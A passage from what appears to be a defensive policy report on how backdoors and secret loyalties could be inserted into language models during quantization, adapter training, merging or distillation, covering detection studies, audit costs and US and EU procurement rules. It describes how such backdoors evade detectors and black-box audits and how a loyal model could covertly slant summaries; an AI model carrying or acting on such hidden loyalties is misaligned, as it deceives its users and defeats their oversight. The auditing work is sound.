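Auditors can approve every adapter or model separately and still know little about the combined model. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) reported pairs of adapters that produced no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests when used separately, but produced unsafe answers to at least 98 per cent of those requests when combined. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported merged models that gave harmful answers to 72 to 85 per cent of such requests, compared with 2 to 24 per cent when they merged unaltered versions of the source models.

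That comparison makes the altered models in the merging study look safer on their own than they were. In each of the two Llama families, one altered model already gave harmful answers to 23 or 26 per cent of requests, up from 1 or 3 per cent before the alteration. An auditor with the original model to compare would probably have noticed. Ding's adapters would have been harder to catch, since neither increased unsafe answers on the standard set.

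Safety test results for individual adapters don't carry over to combinations of them, because small effects can add up and abruptly change a model's behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request if an internal score is above 1.0, and the score for some harmful request is 1.5. Two adapters each lower the score by 0.3. With either one alone, the score is 1.2 and the model still refuses, but with both it is 0.9 and the model complies.

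An adapter can make a model less safe even without an attacker. Ding trained an ordinary coding adapter as a comparison, and it raised the rate of unsafe answers on a harder set of requests from 5.6 to 16.0 per cent. A buyer who combined several such adapters would have to test the result, even if every supplier was honest.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten adapters form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. A repository with 10,000 adapters has about 50 million pairs, so it can't check them all before publication. A ministry needs to test only the combinations it will use. It could approve each one by its complete record of inputs and settings, and the server would then have to refuse anything else.

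In the earlier example, the ministry would have to test the supplier's final file, with hash *h*₈, even if the checkpoint, the coding model and the adapter had each been approved.

### Testing the model in the form that will run

Auditors who test only the checkpoint will miss behaviour that appears after it is quantized, merged or adapted. They therefore need to test the transformed model too, with the same conversation template and serving software used in deployment.

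A useful test is to give the checkpoint and the deployed model the same prompts and compare their answers. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, each unwanted behaviour appeared in at least 11 per cent of the relevant answers after quantization. At that rate, 26 relevant prompts would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But the auditor has to ask the right kind of question. An attacker could also make the behaviour depend on both quantization and a trigger in the input, as in the backdoored image classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested. Comparing answers to ordinary prompts would be unlikely to reveal such a backdoor.

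Some detectors look for backdoors without knowing the trigger, but they may not work on quantized models. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tried five of them on two image classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for traffic signs, making ten detector-classifier pairs at each precision. Each classifier had an ordinary backdoor, active at every precision, that made it give a chosen answer when a small white square appeared in the picture.

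| Precision | Detections out of ten | How often the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 | 99.4–99.8% |
| 8-bit | 0 | 99.4–99.8% |
| 4-bit, simulated | 1 | 91.0–99.3% |

Neural Cleanse made all three detections. The other four detectors failed even at full precision, so the experiment provides little evidence about how quantization affects them.

Neural Cleanse calculates how much a picture must change for the classifier to give each possible answer. An answer that takes unusually little change may be a backdoor's target. For the object classifier at full precision, the target needed a change of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At eight bits, every answer needed a change of 27.9, so no answer stood out.

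Pandey and Ye attribute this to the coarse steps between quantized weights, which make it harder for the detector to search for the smallest change. But the eight-bit classifiers matched the originals' accuracy to one decimal place, and their backdoors worked exactly as often. The problem may therefore lie more in how the detector interacts with the eight-bit software than in the weights. The four-bit test is consistent with this. It rounded the weights but calculated in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the detector still found the traffic-sign backdoor. The detector missed the backdoor in the object classifier, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8 to 52.7 per cent.

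If that explanation is right, auditors could multiply the codes in a quantized file by their scales to get the deployed weights in a form that detectors can handle, then run the detectors in ordinary arithmetic. Nobody appears to have tested this on a large language model, and the results from small image classifiers may not carry over.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization and also testing the exact configuration that will be deployed. Auditors need both because detectors may work better at full precision, but a quantization-conditioned backdoor is inactive there. They also need to test each quantized version separately, since a clean result for an eight-bit file does not show that the four-bit file is safe.

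If the host quantizes the model while loading it, the auditors would have to either load the signed checkpoint themselves with the same software release, settings and type of processor, or test the host's server, where they might see only the model's answers.

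## Could a secret loyalty be inserted at this stage?

An attacker who only prepares a checkpoint depends on someone else to transform it in a way that activates the hidden behaviour, whereas a dishonest party doing the transformation can change the model directly. How much that party could add depends mainly on whether it can train the model, openly or in secret. Researchers have used adapters to give language models a narrow loyalty. With quantization and merging, they have shown simpler behaviour, mainly classifiers that respond to fixed triggers, and the evidence for distillation is indirect. Nobody appears to have inserted a loyalty that works across many kinds of situation.

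### A party that quantizes

Whoever quantizes the model usually holds the full-precision weights, chooses the recipe and calibration data, and produces the file that the buyer runs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that an attacker could add a fixed-trigger backdoor to classifiers during quantization alone, with little loss of accuracy.

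The attacker in their scenario may be someone other than the contractor, such as a hacker who has altered an open-source quantization tool or an employee with administrative access. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system. A contractor could therefore sign a truthful record of its inputs and still deliver a compromised file.

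Re-derivation would expose the change only if the rebuilder used a clean copy of the tool, so at least one rebuilder should compile the tool from reviewed source code. The attack concerns quantizers that use calibration data, such as GPTQ and AWQ, and Liu and Tsai did not test whether honest rebuilds agree for these methods.

A quantizer has the full-precision weights, so it could also train them further, round the result and describe the file as a plain quantized copy. A lineage test would probably accept the file as a relative of the checkpoint. This is an inference from the access a quantizer has. An exact rebuild would expose secret training as well as edits small enough to pass for rounding variation, so for recent GGUF files the quantizer's position is the easiest of the four to check.

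### A supplier of adapters

The supplier of an adapter chooses the training data and the training method, and can test the result as often as it likes before publishing. It can't alter the buyer's prompts, or the base model without changing that model's hash. The buyer gets the adapter's weights but usually not its training data. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that under these conditions an adapter trained to separate harmless prompts from attempts to hijack a model could carry a fixed-trigger backdoor and still do that job about as well as a clean adapter. A buyer might install such an adapter as a security filter.

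Lelle then tried to find the backdoored adapters without using their training data. The main trial covered 30 backdoored and four clean adapters for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. In the behavioural test, the tester puts 21 prefixes in front of prompts that the adapter should flag as attacks, and counts how often each prefix makes it answer "benign". The test raises an alarm if one prefix's rate stands out or if the average rate is too high.

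The tester didn't need to guess the exact trigger, because the backdoors also reacted to other phrases that shared its most distinctive word. The test caught every bad adapter as long as the list included a few of these phrases. Without them, it missed four or five of the 30, depending on the measure. All the adapters it missed had backdoors that worked only some of the time. But the tester still has to include the right words, by luck or foresight. When Lelle trained adapters with a differently worded trigger, one of the two measures failed completely.

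The other test uses only the weights. It calculates the size of the adapter's change BA for each matrix, then measures how much this size varies from matrix to matrix. In the earlier example, BA had the entries 0.02, −0.01, 0.04 and −0.02, so its size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.05. The test also adjusts for the dimensions of the matrix. The sizes varied more in the backdoored adapters.

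Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a richer signature of 20 numbers per adapter, which describe the size of its changes and how concentrated they are in a few directions. For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights, they fitted a simple classifier to 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 100 new ones, half of them backdoored. Each classifier sorted all 100 correctly.

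| Test | Adapters tested | Backdoored adapters found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes, some similar to the trigger | 30 backdoored, 4 clean | 100% | None |
| Prefixes, none similar to the trigger | The same 34 | 83–87% | None |
| Variation in size, 1.5 billion weights | The same 34 | 100% | None |
| Variation in size, 7 billion weights | 19 backdoored, 4 clean | Little better than chance | No usable threshold |
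| 20-number signature, three model families | 150 backdoored, 150 clean | 100% | None |

### How far to trust the adapter tests

The absence of false alarms among four clean adapters is very weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four, so the tests could not have flagged them. In the size test, the gap between the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored one was only about a third of the range of the clean scores. A fifth clean adapter could easily have scored above the threshold and been flagged.

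The size test also failed to carry over to a larger model with 7 billion weights, where a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. At that scale, the random numbers from which training started affected the sizes more than the backdoor did. The test's threshold for rank 16 also caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The behavioural test kept working on the larger model and on a small Llama model with its thresholds unchanged, so Lelle recommends it for screening adapters from outside suppliers.

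The two weight-based studies disagree about what a backdoored adapter looks like. Lelle found that size was the best signal and that concentration in a few directions was close to useless, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest of their signals and concentration one of the stronger ones. Their set-ups may explain why. Lelle's adapters all did the same job and changed every layer, whereas the clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets and changed only the attention weights of one layer. Adapters for different jobs probably differ in size for harmless reasons, which would hide a small increase caused by a backdoor. If so, a buyer can't take a threshold from either study and would have to collect clean adapters for its own base model, rank and type of task.

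The detector raised no false alarms on the 50 clean test adapters in each family, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. That would be acceptable for a ministry checking three adapters, but at that rate a repository screening the 94,320 Qwen adapters listed on Hugging Face would get more than 5,000 false alarms. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and acknowledge that one who did could try to spread the change more evenly.

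*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) weakens any backdoor an adapter may contain, without first deciding whether the adapter is bad. It uses the model's refusal direction, which is its average internal activations on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1) in the base model, the direction is (2, 0). If attaching an adapter changes the direction to (1, 1), the cosine similarity between the two is 0.71, which means the adapter has rotated the direction by 45 degrees. On one Llama model, five backdoored adapters rotated it much further than a clean adapter did. While the model runs, the patch pushes the activations in the last eight layers back towards the base model's direction.

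Across 15 backdoored adapters on three models, the patch cut the attacks' average success rate from 74–78 per cent to 39–50 per cent and lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by one to two points. On a second task, the rate fell only to 42–71 per cent. When Huo and colleagues trained adapters to keep the refusal direction in place, the average reduction shrank from 56 to 22 per cent. They report no detection or false-alarm rates, but the patch changed the accuracy of three clean adapters by less than two points.

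Like ReQOR's correction, the patch and its settings would have to go into the deployment record, because the hashes of the base model and the adapter don't cover them.

### A contributor to a merge

Someone who publishes a model for others to merge can train all of its weights, but other people decide whether to use it, in what proportion and with which other models. Merging also dilutes each contribution. If one of ten contributors moves a weight by 0.05 and the other nine leave it alone, averaging the ten models equally moves it by 0.005.

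Merging a backdoored model with clean ones does not reliably remove the backdoor. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found that one bad contributor among ten could be enough to give a merged image classifier a fixed-trigger backdoor. Simple attacks had success rates below 1 per cent after merging, but stronger ones survived. The merged models' accuracy on ordinary pictures was practically the same with and without the bad contributor, so it did not reveal the backdoor.

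The study treats a backdoor as a difference between two sets of weights:

V = W_backdoored − W_clean

This suggests a defence. The person merging the models trains a simple backdoor of their own, calculates its V, and subtracts a multiple of V from the merged weights. For example, if a merged weight is 0.36, V is 0.04 and the multiple is 0.5, the new weight is 0.34. They don't need to know the attacker's trigger, because different backdoors changed the weights in partly similar directions.

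The subtraction helped only partly. Against an established attack, it lowered the success rate from 84 to about 66 per cent on one set of pictures, and from 27 to between 17 and 21 per cent on another. Against the strongest attack tested, the rate fell from 97 to between 89 and 95 per cent on one set and stayed above 99 per cent on the other. The defence reduced accuracy by less than one point, so a careful developer might still use it when merging models, but it wouldn't make it safe to merge an untrusted contributor's work.

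Pawlak and colleagues also found that some triggers exploited weaknesses already present in the base model and worked even when every contributor was honest. An auditor who finds a trigger in a merged model should therefore test it on the base model before accusing anyone.

A merge record would list a bad parent model but wouldn't show that it was bad, so the parents' own training records matter more. Whoever merges the models could also repeat the merge, leaving out one parent each time, and compare the resulting models' answers. With ten parents, this would take ten extra merges and no training. The method would help only if the test prompts happened to trigger the hidden behaviour, and there appears to be no published trial of it.

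Pawlak and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to later work. The unsafe merged language models described earlier suggest that the risk extends beyond image classifiers.

### A party that distils

The party that distils a model has more freedom than one that quantizes it, merges it or adds an adapter. It chooses the prompts, decides which of the teacher's answers to keep, picks the student's starting weights and trains every weight in the student. A buyer's trust in the teacher is therefore no reason to trust the student.

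Published experiments on distillation mostly involve a bad teacher and an honest developer. The nearest evidence on a dishonest developer comes from the comparison students that Sumit and colleagues trained without a teacher. Some of these learned a fixed trigger from the training examples alone, and a dishonest developer could add such examples to the teacher's real answers. Inspecting the data may not be enough to find them, because training data can pass on a trait without containing any explicit reference to it, as it did for the students that learned science answers from sequences of numbers.

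Saved training data should still expose the simplest kind of interference, where someone invents or edits the teacher's answers. An auditor with a trusted copy of the teacher could run it over a sample of the recorded answers and check that the teacher would have produced them, much as Karvonen and colleagues check a host's tokens. This check would miss selective filtering. If the developer asked the teacher for ten assessments of a foreign government and kept only the most favourable, every answer in the training set would be genuine. The record therefore has to describe the filter exactly enough for somebody else to rerun it on all ten. These conclusions are inferred from how the process works, since nobody appears to have tried it.

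### From a trigger to a loyalty

In nearly all of these experiments, the model only has to recognise a fixed condition, such as a phrase or a white square, and give a fixed response. If the ministry's model were loyal to a foreign state, it would have to work out which reports affect that state's interests, what would help, and how far it could slant a summary without drawing attention. The attacker can't list in advance all the situations in which the model would have to make these judgements.

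Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that Qwen models of three sizes could learn a narrow loyalty to one politician. The loyalty took far more training data than a fixed trigger and was less reliable in conversations unlike the training examples. They trained rank-16 adapters, as in the earlier example, rather than full weights, so a small adapter can carry a narrow loyalty even on a model with 32 billion weights.

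Questioning rarely exposed the loyal models. Lamerton and Roger tried five questioning techniques with auditors who had different amounts of information. Auditors who didn't know the principal found nothing, even when they knew the condition that activated the loyalty. When auditors knew the principal, the most successful technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and most techniques worked far less often. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it knew both the principal and the condition.

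Auditors can confirm a suspected loyalty more easily than they can find one without a suspect in mind. When the auditors knew the condition and tried different politicians, the loyal behaviour appeared in 18 per cent of attempts for the true principal and in 4 to 8 per cent for four others. A ministry could in principle test a list of suspects this way, but with 50 possible principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, it would need 100,000 conversations.

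The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. A language model monitor read 100 conversations sampled from a dataset in which one in eight was poisoned. It gave seven of them its highest rating for concern, and five of those were poisoned. In a dataset with one poisoned conversation in 32, it gave three that rating, and one of those was poisoned. These results are enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might craft data to get past such a monitor.

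A ministry could therefore ask its adapter supplier for the training data as well as the adapter. A dishonest supplier would hand over a clean dataset instead of the real one, but the sampled checks on training described earlier could reveal that the adapter wasn't trained on that dataset.

It is unknown whether the weight-based adapter tests would catch a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tested only the model's answers and recommend that others examine the weights. One reason for doubt is that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to stand out because a simple link from trigger to response dominates the adapter's changes, and a loyalty is not a simple link. Lelle's prefix test checks for a reaction to particular words, but a loyalty may react to a situation that users can describe in many ways. The patch from Huo and colleagues restores refusals, but a model can slant a summary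 without changing what it refuses. However, a loyalty takes more training, which may leave larger traces in the weights.

### How likely is the late route?

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank poisoning of training data as the main way to subvert a model, either in the first, general stage of training or afterwards. They do so partly because a poisoner needs no access to anybody's systems, and because a single success reaches everyone who uses the model. They describe a security researcher who, in 2025, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails.

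The ranking is more consistent with the evidence on transformations than it seems. Adapters and student models are also trained after the general stage, so poisoning their training data is a form of the route that Banerjee and Aarne put first. Only changes made through rounding or merging clearly belong to the lower-priority group. Their paper is also about the developers of the most advanced models, and doesn't rank the risks for a ministry that buys a derived model from a contractor.

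For that ministry, the late route deserves more weight than it has in the ranking. A major developer tests its own checkpoint, outside auditors examine it and many people use it. But perhaps only the contractor and a few officials see an adapter for the ministry's report format. An attacker interested in one ministry needs to change only that ministry's copy, and the change leaves no trace in the copies that other people examine. This is a judgement, because no source measures how much review each stage receives. A point against it is that there are few suspects if something goes wrong.

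Opinions also differ on whether secret loyalties are possible yet. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, simple ones already are. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models have the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but they expect that models may gain these abilities soon. Much of this disagreement is over definitions. That paper counts any undisclosed tendency to advance a principal's interests as a secret loyalty, while Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that pursue those interests on their own initiative across many situations.

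The wider definition suits the ministry better because a model doesn't have to scheme to slant intelligence summaries. The position paper mentions a deployed frontier model that consistently consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Such a simple habit can affect many answers. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic bias the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. That is reassuring only if someone repeats those evaluations after the model's last transformation.

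The position paper calls the threat addressable because a loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives defenders something to look for. The results on adapters partly support this. Knowing the beneficiary made detection possible, but most detection attempts still failed.

The table gives a judgement for each position. "Shown" refers to published experiments, and everything else is inference.

| Position | Fixed trigger | Narrow loyalty | Loyalty across many situations |
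|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizes, changing only the rounding | Shown in classifiers | Unlikely, because rounding leaves little room to teach complex behaviour | Very unlikely |
| Quantizes after secretly training the model | Plausible | Plausible | Not shown, limited mainly by what the model can do |
| Supplies an adapter | Shown in language models | Shown in models with up to 32 billion weights | Not shown, and a small adapter may limit it |
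| Contributes one of many models to a merge | Shown in image classifiers | Doubtful, because merging dilutes it | Unlikely |
| Contributes half of a two-model merge | Plausible | Plausible | Not shown |
| Distils | Plausible, since students have learned triggers from training examples | Plausible | Not shown, but this position has the most room |

The last column depends on the model as much as on the attacker. If a capable model already understands a principal's interests and can plan, an adapter might only need to redirect those abilities, not teach them. Banerjee and Aarne's doubt about current models would then be less reassuring with each new generation, and a small adapter might be enough for a broad loyalty. There is no direct evidence for this yet. The three sizes of Qwen model learned the narrow loyalty about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models learn it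 more easily.

No record or test rules out a secret loyalty inserted by a party that trains the model, so Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions, which they call AI control. The ministry could run the audited checkpoint on a random sample of its reports and have analysts review any cases where its summary differs in substance from the adapted model's. This would be most useful against a slant that affects many summaries, since a random sample would probably miss a loyalty that rarely affects them.

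## What do procurement rules ask about models changed after approval?

A government buyer usually gets the records, rebuilds and tests described so far only if its contract requires them. Under US rules, agencies can demand notice when a vendor replaces a model and can ask whether the vendor has fine-tuned it. But OMB's memorandum on buying language models doesn't mention quantization or merging, and neither do published accounts of the government's main contract clause, so an agency that cares about either has to write its own terms.

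### What the White House tells agencies to ask

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules that federal agencies must follow when they buy AI. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to make sure that the language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral. The memorandum aims to prevent bias, not tampering, but some of its questions apply to both.

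An agency must ask the vendor for four things, none of which identifies the file that will run: an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and a card summarising the model, system or data. The card typically covers training, known risks and test scores.

Agencies may also ask a vendor that isn't the model's developer what it has added to modify the model's output, such as fine-tuning, system prompts or filters. This would cover an adapter the vendor had trained. But a vendor that quantized the model to save memory could reasonably leave the quantization out of its answer, because it wasn't trying to change the output.

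Vought advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when the vendor adds new features or components during a contract. He bases this on M-25-22, OMB's general memorandum on buying AI. A new model version would probably count as one, but the agency has to put the requirement in the contract.

The memorandum doesn't bind agencies buying for national security systems, though OMB encourages them to apply it where practicable. An American agency that wanted summaries of intelligence reports, like the ministry in the earlier examples, would probably be exempt. The requirements also don't apply to models acquired under a free, open-source licence, so an agency could download a volunteer's quantized file without requesting any of these documents. Vought says agencies should still carry out due diligence on such models. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

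### What the contract clause adds

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, has a more demanding clause. It took effect for new solicitations on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before formal rulemaking. GSA's buyers must follow such deviations (GSA, 2026), and a contractor is bound once the clause is in its contract.

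The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the main deadlines. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a "material change", such as adding or replacing a model. If the model's provider is withdrawing a version, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days of hearing from the provider.

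It's unclear whether a four-bit copy of an approved model counts as a replacement. The contractor could argue that it is the same model under the same name, while the agency could point out that every weight has changed. The agency can avoid this dispute by defining a material change as any change to the hash of the deployed files.

A separate deadline depends on how the model behaves. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor has seven days to disclose a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. This could cover damage from quantization. A changed hash is easy to detect, but a contractor that never tests the quantized file may not know it has anything to report.

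The government can also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and can suspend the model at any time. The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), specified tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The passage that Will quotes from the final clause refers only to "the LLM". An agency should restore the draft's wording in its contract, because hidden behaviour can appear in the deployed file without being in the checkpoint.

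### Who has to answer for the transformation

GSA considered a threat close to a secret loyalty while drafting the clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the agency asked whether its June draft adequately addressed foreign owners who could change a model and covertly affect government decisions, even if the contracting company stayed the same.

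The final clause addresses this partly by requiring contractors to disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with that government's requirements. A contractor can't answer this reliably for a merged model without knowing its parent models, so it has a practical reason to collect lineage records.

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that contractors must pass the obligations on to subcontractors that handle government data, including those that fine-tune on it. This requirement therefore doesn't cover a company that quantizes the model without seeing government data, though such a company could do more harm than one that only stores the data. Will quotes Bruce Andrews of NVIDIA, who argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

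That rule makes sense for protecting data but not weights. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. An agency concerned about tampering should add a term covering anyone who can alter the model.

### Guidance that a contract can make binding

In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for American government and industry, published SP 800-218A, a guide to secure development of generative AI. It recommends hashes or signatures for models and records of where models and their derivatives came from. These recommendations are broad enough to cover every transformation, but they are voluntary and don't specify a quantization recipe. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write more concrete voluntary frameworks for protecting AI systems from unauthorized changes.

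Official work on bills of materials for AI is also guidance. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision for these inventories in 2025. An agency that wants to rebuild a model would still have to ask for the recipe used to make it.

Congress has been more forceful on defence purchases. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering and poisoned data. The act binds the Pentagon directly, and contractors only through the terms the Pentagon puts in their contracts. It describes broad risks and doesn't set rules for individual transformations.

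| Document | Binding? | New version | Adapter | Quantization or merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 | On agencies, except for national security systems | Agencies should consider asking for updates | Agencies may ask about fine-tuning | Not mentioned |
| GSA clause | On contractors that have it in their contract | 30 days' notice before replacing a model | Covers fine-tuning on government data | Not mentioned in published accounts |
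| NIST SP 800-218A | No | Recommends signing changes | Recommends tracking derivatives | Included only as derivatives |
| Defence authorization act, 2026 | On the Pentagon | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

### Why the EU's test misses most transformations

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and summarise its training data, among other things. Someone who modifies the model can become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the Act's highest-risk class.

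A common estimate of training computation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens used in training. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be 2.1 × 10²³. A contractor would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens takes at most about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 500,000 times too little. Quantization involves no training at all, with or without an importance matrix.

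The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The adapters that gave Qwen models a narrow loyalty would almost certainly fall far below the Commission's threshold, and so would rounding that activates a backdoor. The Commission set the threshold to determine who has to document a model, not when a buyer should test it again. A much lower threshold would impose a provider's duties on everyone who trains a small adapter, which would be excessive.

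The Act has a more useful test for high-risk AI systems. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A small adapter could meet that definition. Government buyers can't always rely on this test, because the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

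### One model at acceptance

Suppose an agency has approved a checkpoint with 7 billion weights. A contractor trains an adapter on the agency's reports, merges it into the model and quantizes the result to four bits. The agency approved a file of about 14 gigabytes, but the contractor delivers a different one of about 4. The table lists what the agency could require before accepting it, with estimated costs.

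| Requirement | What it tells the agency | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes of the checkpoint, adapter, importance matrix and final file | Which files the contractor says it used and delivered | A few minutes of computing |
| The full recipe, with the steps in order | How to repeat the work | Little if the contractor saves it at the time, but it may be impossible to recover later |
| The adapter's training data and training record | What the contractor says it taught the model | Staff time to inspect the data |
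| A rebuild by the agency or an independent company | Whether the final file follows from the declared inputs | An ordinary computer, access to the weights and expert time if the files don't match |
| Attestation from secure hardware, if a rebuild isn't possible | Whether an approved program produced the file | A suitable server, a review of the program and a modest slowdown |
| Tests on the final file | How the delivered model behaves on the chosen prompts | Mostly the time needed to read answers |

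The last row may be the most expensive. If an unwanted behaviour affects 1 per cent of relevant answers, the agency needs about 300 relevant prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. Comparing each answer with the checkpoint's would take ten hours at two minutes per answer. If the behaviour affects one answer in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 prompts and 100 hours. Software could do the first reading, but analysts would still have to judge the suspicious cases.

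An agency buying a tool for routine correspondence could reasonably settle for hashes, the recipe and a short test. For a tool that produces intelligence summaries, leaving out the training data or the rebuild would be hard to justify, because the contractor itself trained the adapter.

Legal 500 notes that the GSA clause requires contractors to delete fine-tuned weights when the contract ends unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Without that direction, an investigator who later suspects the adapter may have only its hash. To avoid this, the agency could keep a sealed copy of the adapter and the final file.

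### When to approve the model again

The agency should repeat the full approval if the contractor changes the base checkpoint, retrains the adapter, adds another adapter or merges in another model, because each of these can introduce untested behaviour. If the contractor stores the weights in fewer bits, the new file also needs full testing, but the agency can reuse its review of the training data.

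A shorter check is enough for some other changes. If the contractor quantizes the same inputs with a new importance matrix or software release, the agency can repeat the rebuild and a fixed set of tests. It should also rerun those tests after a change to the system prompt, conversation template or serving software, which can all change without altering the hash of the weights. If the same file is copied to another server of the same type, the agency needs to check only the hash and launch settings.

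The people responsible for a model can change even when its files stay the same. If a new subcontractor can now alter the weights, or the contractor has a new owner, the agency should review who has access and confirm that the deployed hash still matches the approved one.

### What vendors object to

Vendors want to keep their weights secret, and the government largely accepts this. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that GSA's June draft also said contractors needn't disclose them. But a hash doesn't reveal the weights, and an agency can send an independent rebuilder to the vendor's premises or accept attestation from secure hardware. The adapter may be easier to obtain, since MeriTalk reports that the government owns custom developments made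 for it.

Frequent updates are harder to handle. Letson and colleagues note that updates that subtly change a model's performance are common, and that contractors will need to monitor performance to meet the seven-day deadline. If updates came monthly, with 30 days' notice for each, an agency would always be evaluating the next version. It could instead stay on one approved version and accept updates twice a year. It could also approve a quantization recipe in advance, so that each new file needs only a rebuild and the fixed tests.

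Staying on an old version can delay security fixes, so the contract needs a procedure for urgent changes. The June draft allowed immediate notice of an urgent change, followed by a description of how to reverse it. An agency could accept such a change temporarily and finish the tests afterwards. The agency has less control if the model's provider withdraws the old version, which is a reason to prefer weights that the agency or its contractor can keep running.

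A vendor that serves a model on several kinds of hardware may need a different quantized file for each. With three kinds of processor and two levels of precision, the agency would have to test six files. The files can share one review of the checkpoint, adapter and training data, so the extra work is mainly rebuilding and testing. The vendor can reduce it by offering the agency fewer versions. Turning off fused arithmetic may also let one GGUF file serve as the reference for builds on both Arm and x86 machines, as it did in Liu and Tsai's trial.

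Contractors also object to passing obligations on to developers who have no contract with them. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models in its comments on the June draft. The objection is easy to meet for custody, because the contractor can check the developer's published signature without the developer's help, and whoever later changes the weights can supply the remaining records.
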